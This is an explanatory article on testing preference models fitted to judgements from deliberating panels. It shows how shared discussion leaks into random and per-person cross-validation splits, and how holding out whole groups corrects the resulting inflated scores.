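# Splitting data from deliberating groups to test preference models: how shared discussion inflates scores, and how holding out whole groups corrects them

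## What is panel data, and what does it mean to test a preference model on held-out judgements?

A deliberating panel is a set of people recruited to discuss questions, usually in small groups, and give their judgements on them. AI companies and researchers convene such panels to find out how the public wants AI systems to behave. An analyst can also fit a statistical model to the judgements and use it to predict what people would prefer in cases the panel never saw. To test the model, the analyst normally sets some judgements aside, fits the model to the rest, and counts how many of the set-aside judgements it predicts correctly.

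This test is weaker when the panel deliberates, because people who discuss a question influence one another. A held-out judgement from one member of a group tends to resemble the other members' judgements, which were used to fit the model. A good score may therefore partly reflect what that group settled on, and the model may do worse on people from a group it has no data about.

### The panel and the levels of its data

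*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a current example, the Industry-Wide Forum that the lab ran in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Its subject was AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. They received briefing materials vetted for balance by outside academics and non-profits, put questions to experts, and discussed the issues in small groups on an online platform. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action.

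A survey is cheaper, but few people have a settled view on what an AI agent should be free to do with their money. The lab's method, Deliberative Polling, aims to find the opinion they would hold once informed. The companies' motive, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), is to understand what people expect of agents that will handle more and more of their transactions.

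Other organisers want a model because their data are incomplete. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, describe online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where thousands of participants submit opinions and nobody can vote on all of them. The platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes. Lequeu and colleagues warn that these predictions can amplify, suppress or reorder the support shown in the real votes, so model errors can change how people read the outcome.

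The smallest unit in panel data is a judgement, which is one person's rating or choice on one item, recorded as one row. An item is whatever the person judges, such as a proposal or a pair of AI replies. Each judgement belongs to a person, each person to a group, and each group to an event, and each level makes the judgements within it more alike. One person's ratings reflect that person's habits, such as rating everything high. Members of a group share a conversation, and everybody at an event shares the briefing materials and the experts.

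Items cut across people, groups and events rather than nesting within them, because people in every group may judge the same item. Each row therefore belongs to an item and to a person, and through that person to a group and an event.

The timing of a judgement also matters. In the same month as the agents forum, Meta and the Stanford lab held a sister event on AI wearables with 319 participants from the United States. Over the day, small-group discussions alternated with plenary sessions in which experts answered the small groups' questions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Participants filled in a survey before and after the event. A control group answered both surveys but did not attend, which lets the lab separate the event's effect from other causes of opinion change.

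Some opinions changed much more than others. Opposition to AI glasses that constantly process the wearer's surroundings and automatically choose when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and the share of people with no answer on that proposal fell from 13.3% to 3.9%. The average rating of glasses that ask permission before each recording barely changed.

Before the discussion, participants have not yet influenced one another's judgements. If the organiser assigned them to groups at random, members of the same group have no more in common at that stage than members of different groups. After the discussion, they may have more in common. We cannot tell from the wearables figures alone whether they do, because a persuasive expert in a plenary session would shift every group alike. The next section covers the evidence on influence within groups.

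Some panels also produce a group verdict. In Mushkani's *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), participants in Montréal rated images of streets individually, discussed the same images in small groups, and then recorded one collective evaluation per group. Mushkani calls the individual ratings and the group verdicts "non-equivalent". One difference for an analyst is that a verdict from a group of five counts as a single observation, however many people agreed to it. "Judgement" here always means an individual's judgement.

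### What a preference model takes in and gives out

A preference model is a model fitted to judgements so that it predicts which output people will prefer. When developers use it to train another model, its usual name is a reward model. In the standard form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the model takes in a prompt and a reply and gives out one number, the reply's score. To predict a choice between two replies, the analyst scores both and converts the difference into a probability. If the scores are a and b, then

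P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

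Each training example is a pair of replies in which a judge preferred one (the "chosen" reply) to the other (the "rejected" reply). The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen reply the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also measures accuracy.

The formula has no term for the person judging, so the model makes the same prediction for everyone. If 28 of 40 people prefer the first reply and 12 the second, the model can reach at most 70% accuracy on that pair, by predicting the majority's choice. It has to learn which reply the majority prefers from the judgements in its training data. A model that fills in missing votes also needs some information about each participant to tell them apart. A group's shared opinion can influence either kind of model, through the majority in the training data or through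 what the model has learned about particular people.

### Training set, test set and leakage

An analyst fits the model to one set of judgements, the training set, and scores it on judgements kept back for that purpose, the test set. The two sets must be separate because a model that only repeated the answers it had already seen would score perfectly on them but could not predict new ones, as *Cross-validation* explains in the manual for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

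A single split wastes data and makes the result depend on which rows happen to be in the test set. Cross-validation reduces both problems. The analyst divides the data into k parts, called folds, then fits the model on all but one fold and tests it on the one left out. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, and reports the average score over the k rounds.

Testing on held-out judgements is meant to estimate generalisation, which is how well the model does on cases outside its data. For a panel, the generalisation target might be a new member of a group already in the data, a group that has never met, or a new item. All of these are reasonable targets, but a score that measures performance on one can be badly wrong about another.

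Ordinary cross-validation assumes that the rows are independent draws from one process. The scikit-learn manual says this rarely holds in practice and recommends splitting by group when the samples come from different subjects, experiments or measuring devices. However, the library's most convenient splitting function cannot take groups into account.

This problem is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model in a way that will not happen in the intended use, and so raises the test score. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, produced by how someone collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is because this relationship is absent from the cases the researcher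 is making a claim about. They distinguish eight types under three headings, and the right-hand column below gives an example of how each could arise with a panel.

| Heading | Type | Example with panel data |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | Scoring the model on the judgements that trained it |
| | Pre-processing on both sets | Adjusting for harsh and generous raters with averages that include test judgements |
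| | Feature selection on both sets | Choosing which facts about participants to use after looking at all the data |
| | Duplicates | One judgement stored twice, with a copy on each side |
| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | Giving the model the group's collective verdict as an input |
| Test set not drawn from the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | Training on this year's forum and testing on last year's |
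| | Dependence between training and test data | Members of one group on both sides |
| | Sampling bias | Dropping everyone who found the items hard to judge |

Dependence between training and test data is the type of leakage that matters most for deliberating panels. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from the study of diseased tissue, where researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had put different observations of the same patient in both sets. Their score therefore measured performance on patients the model had already seen. The same problem arises when judgements from one discussion group appear in both sets.

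Kapoor and Narayanan accept dependence between training and test data only when the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. A platform that fills in missing votes for people who have already taken part will always have data from those people and their fellow discussants, so a test that includes such data is fair. The same test would be unfair for a company that wants to know what the wider public would prefer, because almost no one in the public belongs to a group in the data.

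The mistake is common in other fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list with a table updated in May 2024, collects 41 papers from 30 fields that found such errors, affecting 648 papers in all. In eleven of the 41 entries, the pitfalls include dependence between training and test data, in fields including satellite imaging and law. None of the entries concerns preference models, so the list doesn't show how often the error occurs with panels.

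### Three ways to split 800 judgements

Suppose 8 groups of 5 people each hold a discussion, and afterwards every member, working alone, judges the same 20 pairs of AI replies by choosing the better reply in each pair. The 40 people produce 800 judgements, 100 from each group and 40 on each pair. One test judgement might be the one that Ana, a member of group 3, gave on pair 7.

A **random split** assigns individual judgements to training or test by chance. With a fifth of the data held out, the test set has 160 judgements, about 4 from each person and 20 from each group. If Ana's judgement on pair 7 is in the test set, the training set still contains, on average, about 15 of her 19 other judgements and 3 of the 4 judgements that the rest of group 3 gave on pair 7. The chance that it contains none of those four is about 1 in 660.

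A **per-person split** puts all of a person's judgements in either the training set or the test set, but members of the same group can be in different sets. The analyst might make five folds of 8 people, with one person from each group in every fold. The test set again has 160 judgements. When Ana is in the test set, the training set has none of her judgements, but it has those of all four other members of her group on pair 7. The model therefore has slightly more information from her group about that pair than it had under the random split.

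**Grouped cross-validation** places every group wholly in training or wholly in test. With four folds, each test set would contain 2 groups, or 200 judgements. The most thorough form, **leave-one-group-out**, uses each group in turn as the whole test set. When group 3 is held out, the model is tested on that group's 100 judgements and trained on the 700 judgements of the other 35 people, so it has no training data from anyone who was in the room with Ana. After eight rounds, every judgement has been in the test set once.

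| For Ana's judgement on pair 7, the training set contains: | Random split | Per-person split | Leave-one-group-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's judgements on other pairs | about 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Judgements on pair 7 from the rest of group 3 | about 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Judgements on pair 7 from other groups | about 28 | 28 | 35 |

The amount the middle row adds to the score depends on how similar the members of a group are, and a later section gives the calculation.

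The bottom row is nonzero under every split because all 20 pairs appear in both training and test. Even leave-one-group-out therefore measures how well the model predicts a new group's choices between replies that other groups have already judged. Testing predictions about new replies requires holding out pairs too. Mushkani took a similar precaution with the street images, sorting 120 of them into 60 sets of nearby or overlapping views and keeping each set on one side of the split. This stops a model from scoring well on a near-copy of an image it has already seen. Splitting by image does not, on its own, separate people who discussed the images together.

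## How strongly do members of a group influence each other's judgements?

Members of a discussion group often give similar judgements. They may have influenced each other, agreed before they met, or been persuaded by the same moderator. In each case, a model can predict one member's judgement from the others', so the cause makes little difference to someone testing the model. It matters more to an organiser who wants to know how similar the judgements will be, or how to make them less similar.

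The evidence on how strongly group members influence each other is mixed. At carefully run events, groups become only slightly more uniform on average, but people's opinions shift depending on who they sat with. Both can happen because a whole group can move in one direction without its members moving closer together.

### Three sources of likeness

*Unit of Analysis* (Kenny, 2024) gives three reasons why answers from one group may be related, drawing on Kenny and Judd (1986). The first is composition, meaning who is in the group. Friends who sign up together probably shared opinions already. The second is common fate, meaning whatever affected this group and not the others, such as its moderator, a different version of the briefing, or the order in which people spoke. A briefing given to every group doesn't count, because it makes members of different groups just as alike. The third is influence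 between members, through argument, example or the awkwardness of disagreeing.

Kenny, Kashy and Cook (2006) explain in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, a textbook on data from pairs of people, that randomly assigning people to pairs makes similarity from composition unlikely but does not remove similarity from shared experience or influence. People can share an experience without meeting, as two patients of the same doctor do, so two discussion groups with the same moderator might resemble each other.

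Random assignment evens out differences in group composition only on average. If the public is evenly divided on a proposal, about three in eight randomly chosen groups of five will have at least four people on the same side. Discussion can still build on these chance imbalances.

Separating influence from shared experience is harder. Kenny (2023), in *Understanding Group Effects Using the Co-Partner Design*, compares two models of a three-person group. If members influence one another, the first person's score is

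Y1 = m + p2 + p3 + e1,

where m is the overall average, p2 and p3 are the effects that the other two members have on anyone who sits with them, and e1 is whatever is left over. If the group shares an experience instead, the score is

Y1 = m + I + e1,

where I is one effect common to the whole group. When each person sits in only one group, the data cannot show which model is right.

The solution is to rotate people between groups. Nine people can meet in threes over four rounds so that everyone sits with each of the other eight exactly once. If ratings rise in whichever group a particular person joins, that person is the likely cause. Most panels keep their groups fixed or don't plan the rotation, so an analyst can usually measure how alike members' ratings are but can't tell why.

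### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or rho, is the usual measure of how alike the judgements of members of the same group are. For judgements on one item, rho is the share of the variation that lies between groups. It is also the correlation between the judgements of two members of the same group.

To calculate it for groups of n people, the analyst needs two quantities. W is the variance inside a group, averaged over the groups. B is the variance of the group averages, multiplied by n. If group membership made no difference, B and W would be about equal, because averages of n independent people have a variance n times smaller than that of individuals. Then

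rho = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W).

Suppose nine people rate a proposal, and their ratings are the numbers 1 to 9. The table shows three ways to sort these ratings into three groups.

| Ratings in each group | Group averages | B | W | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5, 6 / 7, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 27 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1, 3, 6 / 2, 5, 8 / 4, 7, 9 | 3.3, 5, 6.7 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.05 |
| 1, 5, 9 / 2, 6, 7 / 3, 4, 8 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 10 | −0.50 |

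In the top row, a person's group predicts their rating almost exactly. In the middle row, rho is close to zero even though there are group averages of 3.3 and 6.7. Averages of only three people differ that much by chance.

When the data cover several items, the analyst first subtracts each item's average. Otherwise, an item that everybody likes would make all judgements on it look related. Rho therefore measures how much groups differ, so a panel in which everyone agrees on every item shows no group effect.

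The measure also works for choices between two replies. If the public is evenly split on a pair, two strangers choose the same reply 50% of the time. For two members of the same group, the probability is 50% plus half of rho. A rho of 0.10 therefore raises their agreement to 55%. This increase is hard to notice in a single group, but its effect accumulates over many judgements.

Rho can also be negative, as in the bottom row. Suppose every group of four splits two against two. Each member then agrees with one of the other three and disagrees with two, but would agree with half the people in other groups. Members of the same group are therefore less alike than people from different groups, and rho is −1/3. An organiser can produce the same pattern before anyone speaks by seating people with opposed views together.

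The lowest possible value is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for groups of five and only −0.07 for groups of fifteen, so strongly negative values are possible only in small groups. Many standard statistical models cannot represent negative values because they express likeness as a variance, which cannot be negative. Kenny therefore recommends using a correlation, and *The Statistical Analysis of Data From Small Groups* (Kenny, Mannetti and colleagues, 2002) proposes a method that allows for negative likeness.

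Studies of other kinds of group give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Kenny reports on 108 people who each worked in four different three-person problem-solving groups and rated how much they liked their partners. The group accounted for 6.9% of the variation in liking, the particular partners for another 6.7%, and the rater's own tendency to like people for 51.6%. Among 45 golfers who played in 432 teams, the team accounted for 1.5% of the variation in individual scores and the golfer for 68.7%.

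The liking and golf cases both suggest that a person's own habits can matter far more than the group, though neither is much like an opinion on what an AI agent should be allowed to do. Research on deliberation has mostly used other measures, which have to be converted before we can infer anything about rho from them.

### Do groups become more uniform?

The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, the kind of event behind the forums on AI agents and wearables. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls, held between 1994 and 2009 on subjects from crime to health care. They report 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, though their table of events adds up to slightly more. The analysis covers 2,601 group–issue pairs, each consisting of one group's opinions on one issue.

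The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each group before and after the event. They looked for three changes that critics of group discussion fear. Homogenisation means that the standard deviation of opinion within the group falls. Polarisation means that the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means that the average moves towards the initial opinion of the group's more advantaged members.

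| Change | Average size | Share of group–issue pairs showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |

All of these are small. If two people in a group of 20 with a middling spread of opinion moved a tenth of the scale towards the group's average, that group would homogenise more than the groups here did on average. Participants still changed their opinions, with the average person moving by about a fifth of the scale on each issue.

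Luskin and colleagues credit their result to the design of the events. Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random, provide balanced briefings, discourage shows of hands and collect opinions in confidential questionnaires. They never ask a group to reach a decision. The researchers expect more homogenisation where groups must agree on something, because the task then includes pressure to agree. Their result is therefore a poor guide to a panel that negotiates a joint statement before members give individual judgements.

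Even the small amount of homogenisation may not all come from discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online events that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. Each had a randomly assigned control group that only answered the two surveys. In 2022, 6,342 people deliberated and 6,101 served as controls. In 2023, 1,529 deliberated and 1,094 served as controls.

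The controls' opinions also converged, with variance on the typical question falling by 6.8% in 2022 and 5.8% in 2023, apparently because people answer somewhat differently the second time they see a survey. A 6.8% fall in variance is a fall of about 3.5% in the standard deviation, or about 0.0085 for a group with a standard deviation of 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues use as their example of a middling spread. Repeating the survey could therefore account for a good part of their 0.013, although the events and questions were different.

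Deliberation had a less uniform effect. Among the people who deliberated in 2022, variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions and fell on the other 43, while among the controls it rose on only two. In 2023, variance fell on 40 of 44 questions for those who deliberated. Discussion seems to make people's views more similar on some questions and less similar on others, so large changes can cancel out in an average over many questions.

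Goyal and colleagues mainly studied what they call opinion mixing, or how far deliberation changes the order of participants from least to most favourable. They measured it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 if nobody changes places. The median tau was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for the controls in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. Tau was lower for those who deliberated on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

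The difference is very consistent but modest. A tau of 0.248 means that about 62% of pairs of participants kept their order, compared with 65% among the controls. The difference shows that people did more than move towards a common average.

However, these comparisons pool all participants across rooms, so they cannot show whether people ended up closer to their own group than to others. The homogenisation figures have a similar limitation, because they measure the spread within groups but not the distance between them.

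For example, suppose the standard deviation within every group stays at 0.245, but half the groups move up the scale by 0.1 and the other half move down by 0.1. Homogenisation is zero, but the variance between groups is now 0.01, compared with 0.06 within them, so rho has risen from 0 to 0.14.

Groups can also become more uniform without becoming more distinct from each other, as when everyone at an event converges on the same answer. Homogenisation of 0.013 could therefore occur with a rho of zero, or with a rho of about 0.10 if the standard deviation fell from 0.245 to 0.232 and the lost variation reappeared as differences between groups. The Deliberative Polls give good reason not to assume that dependence is large, but they don't show that it is absent.

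### Do opinions follow the group?

A better test is whether people's opinions depend on the group they happened to join. In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in nineteen US cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. The organisers seated people in each city at random, typically ten to a table. Political scientists surveyed them before and after on six proposals, including higher taxes on the rich and cuts to defence spending. A total of 2,793 people at 339 tables completed at least one survey.

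The researchers estimated each person's position on a left–right scale from their answers before the event. They tested whether people's later opinions depended on the average position of the others at their table. Because the seating was random, such a link cannot arise from like-minded people choosing to sit together.

The way people's views moved was strongly linked to the views of the others at their table. The more conservative the others were, the further people moved in a conservative direction, and the same held for liberal tables. Conservatives at conservative tables did not move further than anyone else, so the researchers found no sign of polarisation.

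They also found that changes of opinion on individual proposals were related among people at the same table, even after allowing for movement on the left–right scale. This was clearest for cutting government programmes, cutting defence, taxing the rich and introducing a federal sales tax. The pattern was the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives, and the main findings held up in data from a similar event on health care in California.

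The effect of table composition is good evidence that members influence one another, because only the other people at a table could pass on their prior opinions. The similarity between tablemates' judgements of particular proposals is weaker evidence. It might also reflect shared experience, since each table had its own moderator, although the moderators had instructions to stay out of the argument.

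For a preference model, these would be two kinds of group effect. A shift along the left–right scale affects a group's judgements on many items, while a shift on the sales tax affects only that item. Both shifts appeared even though participants filled in the final survey privately, which should have reduced pressure to conform.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern by looking at what people said. Their third event, held in 2021 with 38 US post-secondary institutions, had 617 participants in 116 randomly assigned rooms and no control group. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal under discussion (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). The researchers compared each room's average rating with the change in its members' average opinion on a 0–10 scale.

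When a room's statements were one point more supportive, its opinion moved 1.6 points further in favour, after adjustment for its initial opinion and the topic. This alone doesn't prove influence, because people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would both speak and vote differently. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only people who had said nothing about the proposal, on average 28% of a room. Their opinions moved by 1.2 points.

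That result is harder to attribute to people reporting opinions they had just voiced. It is still a correlation, and some unmeasured feature of a room could have influenced both speakers and listeners. But it agrees with the evidence from the budget tables that what happens in a group affects its members' later judgements.

The evidence on uniformity and on movement is compatible. If everyone at a conservative table moves a little to the right, the spread of opinion at the table hardly changes, but the distance from other tables grows. None of these studies reports the resulting rho, so an analyst with a new panel has to estimate it. The best data for this are private judgements made before and after discussion, because under random assignment any clear rise in rho comes from influence or shared experience.

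### Agreement in small expert groups

Panels that write rules for AI systems are often much smaller than a Deliberative Poll, and their members work together on a joint text. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested software that lets experts draft instructions for a language model together and immediately see how the model's replies change. They recruited 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts, and divided them into eight groups of two to four people for 90-minute sessions.

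The researchers observed that participants tended to agree with other group members and rarely challenged them directly. The researchers suggest this was because people wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with new collaborators. In four of the eight groups, members already knew one another professionally.

This fits the expectation that a joint task encourages agreement, but it is weak evidence about influence. Feng and colleagues do not report how many disagreements there were, and they did not collect private opinions before the discussion, so the experts may have agreed from the start. Each group also gave generally favourable ratings to a policy written by another group in the same field, and the researchers suspect that common professional training was one reason.

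If so, much of the agreement was common to the whole profession. Such agreement would raise the average for an item in every group and leave rho unchanged. An analyst therefore cannot infer a large group effect from a harmonious discussion, and needs to compare the group with others that judged the same items.

### Groups of language models

Researchers can simulate a group's discussion to estimate how much its members will come to agree, which seems cheaper than studying real groups. They give each of several language-model agents one participant's opinion, let the agents talk, and record the agents' final opinions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) checked this method against DeliData, a collection of 500 online group discussions with 1,974 participants.

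The groups in DeliData worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each participant answered before and after the discussion. Shao used 400 groups to adjust the simulation and kept 100 to test it. Each agent started from one real participant's initial answer and could not see the solution or the human conversation.

The consensus rate for the human groups depends heavily on whether silent participants count. About a fifth of participants never posted a message. Of the 100 groups, 24% reached full consensus if these participants' last recorded selections count as their final answers, and 57% did if only people who posted count. The fairest comparison with the agents, which almost always spoke, uses the 45 groups in which every human took part.

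In those groups, 51.1% of the human discussions ended in full consensus. The simulated groups did so 85.2% of the time with the model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Consensus also remained high when Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words. With those words, 74% of all groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also ran the discussions with the agents' messages hidden from one another. In chat mode, full consensus fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement depended on the exchange. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, so the agents mostly reached the same answer separately, as one might expect from copies of a single model. This similarity comes from the group's composition, and assigning the agents to groups at random would not remove it.

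The error can also go the other way. In a small additional test, Shao used agents to replay a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups. The agents kept to their initial opinions more than the students did, and converged less. Five groups are too few to establish a rule, but what most panels discuss is closer to a question about values than to a logic puzzle.

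A simulated panel could therefore give an estimate of rho that is too high or too low, and its designer could not tell which without human data. High consensus, even if it were realistic, would not show how large rho is, because groups do not differ from one another if they all reach the same answer. A team that tests a preference model on simulated groups learns how well it predicts groups of those agents, but needs judgements from real groups to learn how strongly people's judgements depend on the group they were in.

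## Why do random and per-person splits make a model look better than it is?

Under both splits, the training set usually includes judgements of the same item by other members of the test person's group. The model would not have these judgements for a new group. How much they raise the score depends on how alike the members are, how many of them are in the training set, and whether the model can distinguish between groups.

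### A choice between two replies

Suppose each group discusses a pair of AI replies and settles on a verdict, which is equally likely to favour either reply. Each member then judges alone and follows the group's verdict with probability 0.8. The public is evenly split overall, so no model can correctly predict the choice of someone from a new group more than half the time.

We can predict one member's choice, say Ana's, by copying the majority of her four group-mates, and flipping a coin if they split two against two.

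| Group-mates who follow the verdict | Probability | Chance that the copied choice matches the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.1536 | 1/2 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.0272 | 0 |

The copied choice matches the verdict with probability 0.4096 + 0.4096 + 0.0768 = 0.896. The prediction is right if the copied choice and Ana's choice both match the verdict, or if neither does:

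0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 0.7376.

A per-person split would therefore give this model an accuracy of about 74%. For a member of a new group, it is right 50% of the time, because other groups' verdicts don't help predict the new group's verdict. The whole 24-point difference comes from having Ana's group-mates in the training set.

The group effect in this example is strong. Two members of a group make the same choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which corresponds to a rho of 0.36. If rho is 0.10, members follow the verdict about 66% of the time, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 57%, which still makes a worthless model look slightly useful.

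### Ratings

With ratings, we can derive a general formula. Write each rating as

rating = item average + u + e,

where u is the group effect on that item and e is the individual remainder. Assume that we know the item averages, that ratings have a variance of 1 around them, and that u and all the remainders are independent. The variance of u is then rho and the variance of e is 1 − rho.

Suppose n of Ana's group-mates are in the training set. Subtract the item average from each of their ratings and take the mean. This mean equals u plus the average of n remainders, so its variance is

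rho + (1 − rho)/n = (1 + (n − 1) rho)/n.

Its covariance with Ana's own deviation from the item average is rho, because u is the only part they share. The best linear prediction of Ana's deviation is the group-mates' mean multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance, or n rho/(1 + (n − 1) rho). The share of the variance in ratings that this prediction explains is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the mean:

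R = n rho² / (1 + (n − 1) rho).

| rho | 1 group-mate | 4 group-mates | 14 group-mates | No limit on group-mates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 19% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 47% | 50% |

For a new group, n is zero, so the share is zero in every row. When rho is positive, the apparent gain cannexceed rho, but it gets closer to rho as groups grow. The gain is therefore larger for a panel with groups of fifteen than for one with groups of five and the same rho.

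A model can also do worse than the item average on a new group if it wrongly applies the adjustment for a group in the training data. That adjustment has variance R and is unrelated to the new ratings, so the average squared error rises from 1 to 1 + R. With a rho of 0.3 and four group-mates, the error would be 0.81 in the test and 1.19 in use. If the analyst switches the adjustment off for new groups, the error in use is 1.

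The formula also holds when rho is negative. If members of a group tend to disagree, a flexible enough model can learn to predict the opposite of what the group-mates said, which also raises its score.

### Why keeping each person's judgements together is not enough

A rating can be broken down into the item average and four other influences: the person's own habits, a group effect on all items, a group effect on one item, and whatever is left over. The first three can leak. The table shows how many training judgements carry information about each of these three when the test judgement is one of Ana's, in the earlier example of 8 groups, 40 people and 20 pairs.

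| Influence on Ana's judgement | Random split | Per-person split | Leave-one-group-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own habits | about 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Group effect on all items | about 79 | 80 | 0 |
| Group effect on this item | about 3 | 4 | 0 |

The per-person split removes the effect of Ana's habits but leaves both group effects. In the coin-flip example, the model scores 74% under this split and about 73% under a random one. With real data, the total score may still fall because the model can no longer use personal habits.

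One might hope that a random split would separate many group-mates by luck. Guignard, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2024), in *Some combinatorics of data leakage induced by clusters*, worked out how often this happens. A cluster here is the set of judgements that share an effect, such as the five judgements that group 3 gave on pair 7. If an analyst puts k of N judgements in the test set at random, and every cluster has r members, the expected share of test judgements with no cluster-mate in training is

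C(N − r, N − k) / C(N − 1, N − k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a large dataset, this is close to (k/N)^(r − 1), the chance that all the cluster-mates also land in the test set.

With five folds, a fifth of the data is in the test set, so for groups of five, the share of test judgements with no group-mates in the training data is about 0.2⁴, or 0.2%. This is in line with the earlier figure of about 1 in 660 for Ana's judgement. Making the test set bigger barely helps. The analyst would have to hold out about 84% of the data for even half of the test judgements to have no group-mates in the training data.

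Guignard and colleagues also give an example from farming. They had 521 measurements of wheat yield from six varieties, grown in 29 combinations of place and year, with up to three repeat plots of each variety. They wanted to predict yields in a new place and year. Keeping repeat plots together resembles a per-person split, because plots from the same place and year still appear in both the training and test data. Tested this way, the model appeared to explain about 32% of the variance in yield. When the researchers held out whole combinations of place and year, it explained about 6%.

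### Effects on one item and on all items

A group effect on a single item can leak only through judgements of that item. Ana has four group-mates, so there are at most four such judgements (n ≤ 4). A group effect on all items leaks through everything her group-mates judged. Suppose this effect accounts for 10% of the variance, and the rest is independent from one judgement to the next. The 80 judgements from Ana's group-mates then let the model explain about 9% of the variance, compared with 3% for an equally large effect on one item. Strong personal habits would reduce the 9%, because 80 judgements from four people give less information about the group than 80 judgements from 80 people.

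The distinction also matters if the analyst holds out items instead of groups. No one in the training set has judged the test items, so effects on single items can't leak. But a group that left its discussion generally wary of AI agents will be wary on the test items too, and the model can learn this from the training items.

Some group effects that apply to all items disappear when people choose between two replies. If a discussion makes a group more generous, its members rate both replies higher, and the difference between the two ratings stays the same. An effect on all items changes choices only if it favours one kind of reply, for example if the group comes to prefer replies that ask the user's permission first.

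### How a model can use the group effect

The model in the coin-flip example directly copies the judgements of Ana's group-mates. A real preference model can do something similar only if its inputs reveal which group a judgement came from.

The most obvious input is a group label. A model might use it to give each group its own adjustment, estimated from that group's training judgements. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes a model of hospital stays with an adjustment for each hospital. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the model estimated a hospital's adjustment from the other nine folds and used it to predict the held-out stays. It had no adjustments for 20 hospitals outside the training data, so its predictions for them used only the inputs common to all hospitals.

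This leak is easy to find because the analyst put the label there. Statisticians distinguish a conditional prediction, which uses the estimated effect of a known group, from a marginal one, which averages over the effects a group might have. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) notes that predictions for a new group should be marginal. In the coin-flip example, a conditional prediction can be right 80% of the time if the verdict is known, while a marginal one can be right 50% of the time.

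A transcript of the discussion also labels the group, though less obviously. Goyal and colleagues found that the link between what people said in a room and how opinions there moved was stronger where speakers gave more reasons and examples. A model given transcripts could therefore learn a general rule, that groups which speak well of a proposal end up rating it well. That rule should carry over to a new group if the model has that group's transcript. But the model could instead use the transcript to identify the group and look up how its other members voted. Either method raises the score under a random or per-person split, so the analyst can't tell from the score which one the model has learned.

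The participants' own words can also identify their group. If the model's input includes each person's written reasons, the reasons from one group may share a phrase or an example that came up in its discussion. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), a study of datasets for language understanding, models did better when told which worker had written an example, and they could often identify the worker from the text alone. Whether models could recognise a discussion group as easily is an open question, since several people who share a few phrases are harder to identify than one person with a consistent style.

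The text of an item is enough to identify the group if only one group judged it. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) collected data of this kind for *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote opinions on a political question, a language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and the same people rated them. The reward model used the question, one person's opinion and a statement to predict how much that person would agree with the statement.

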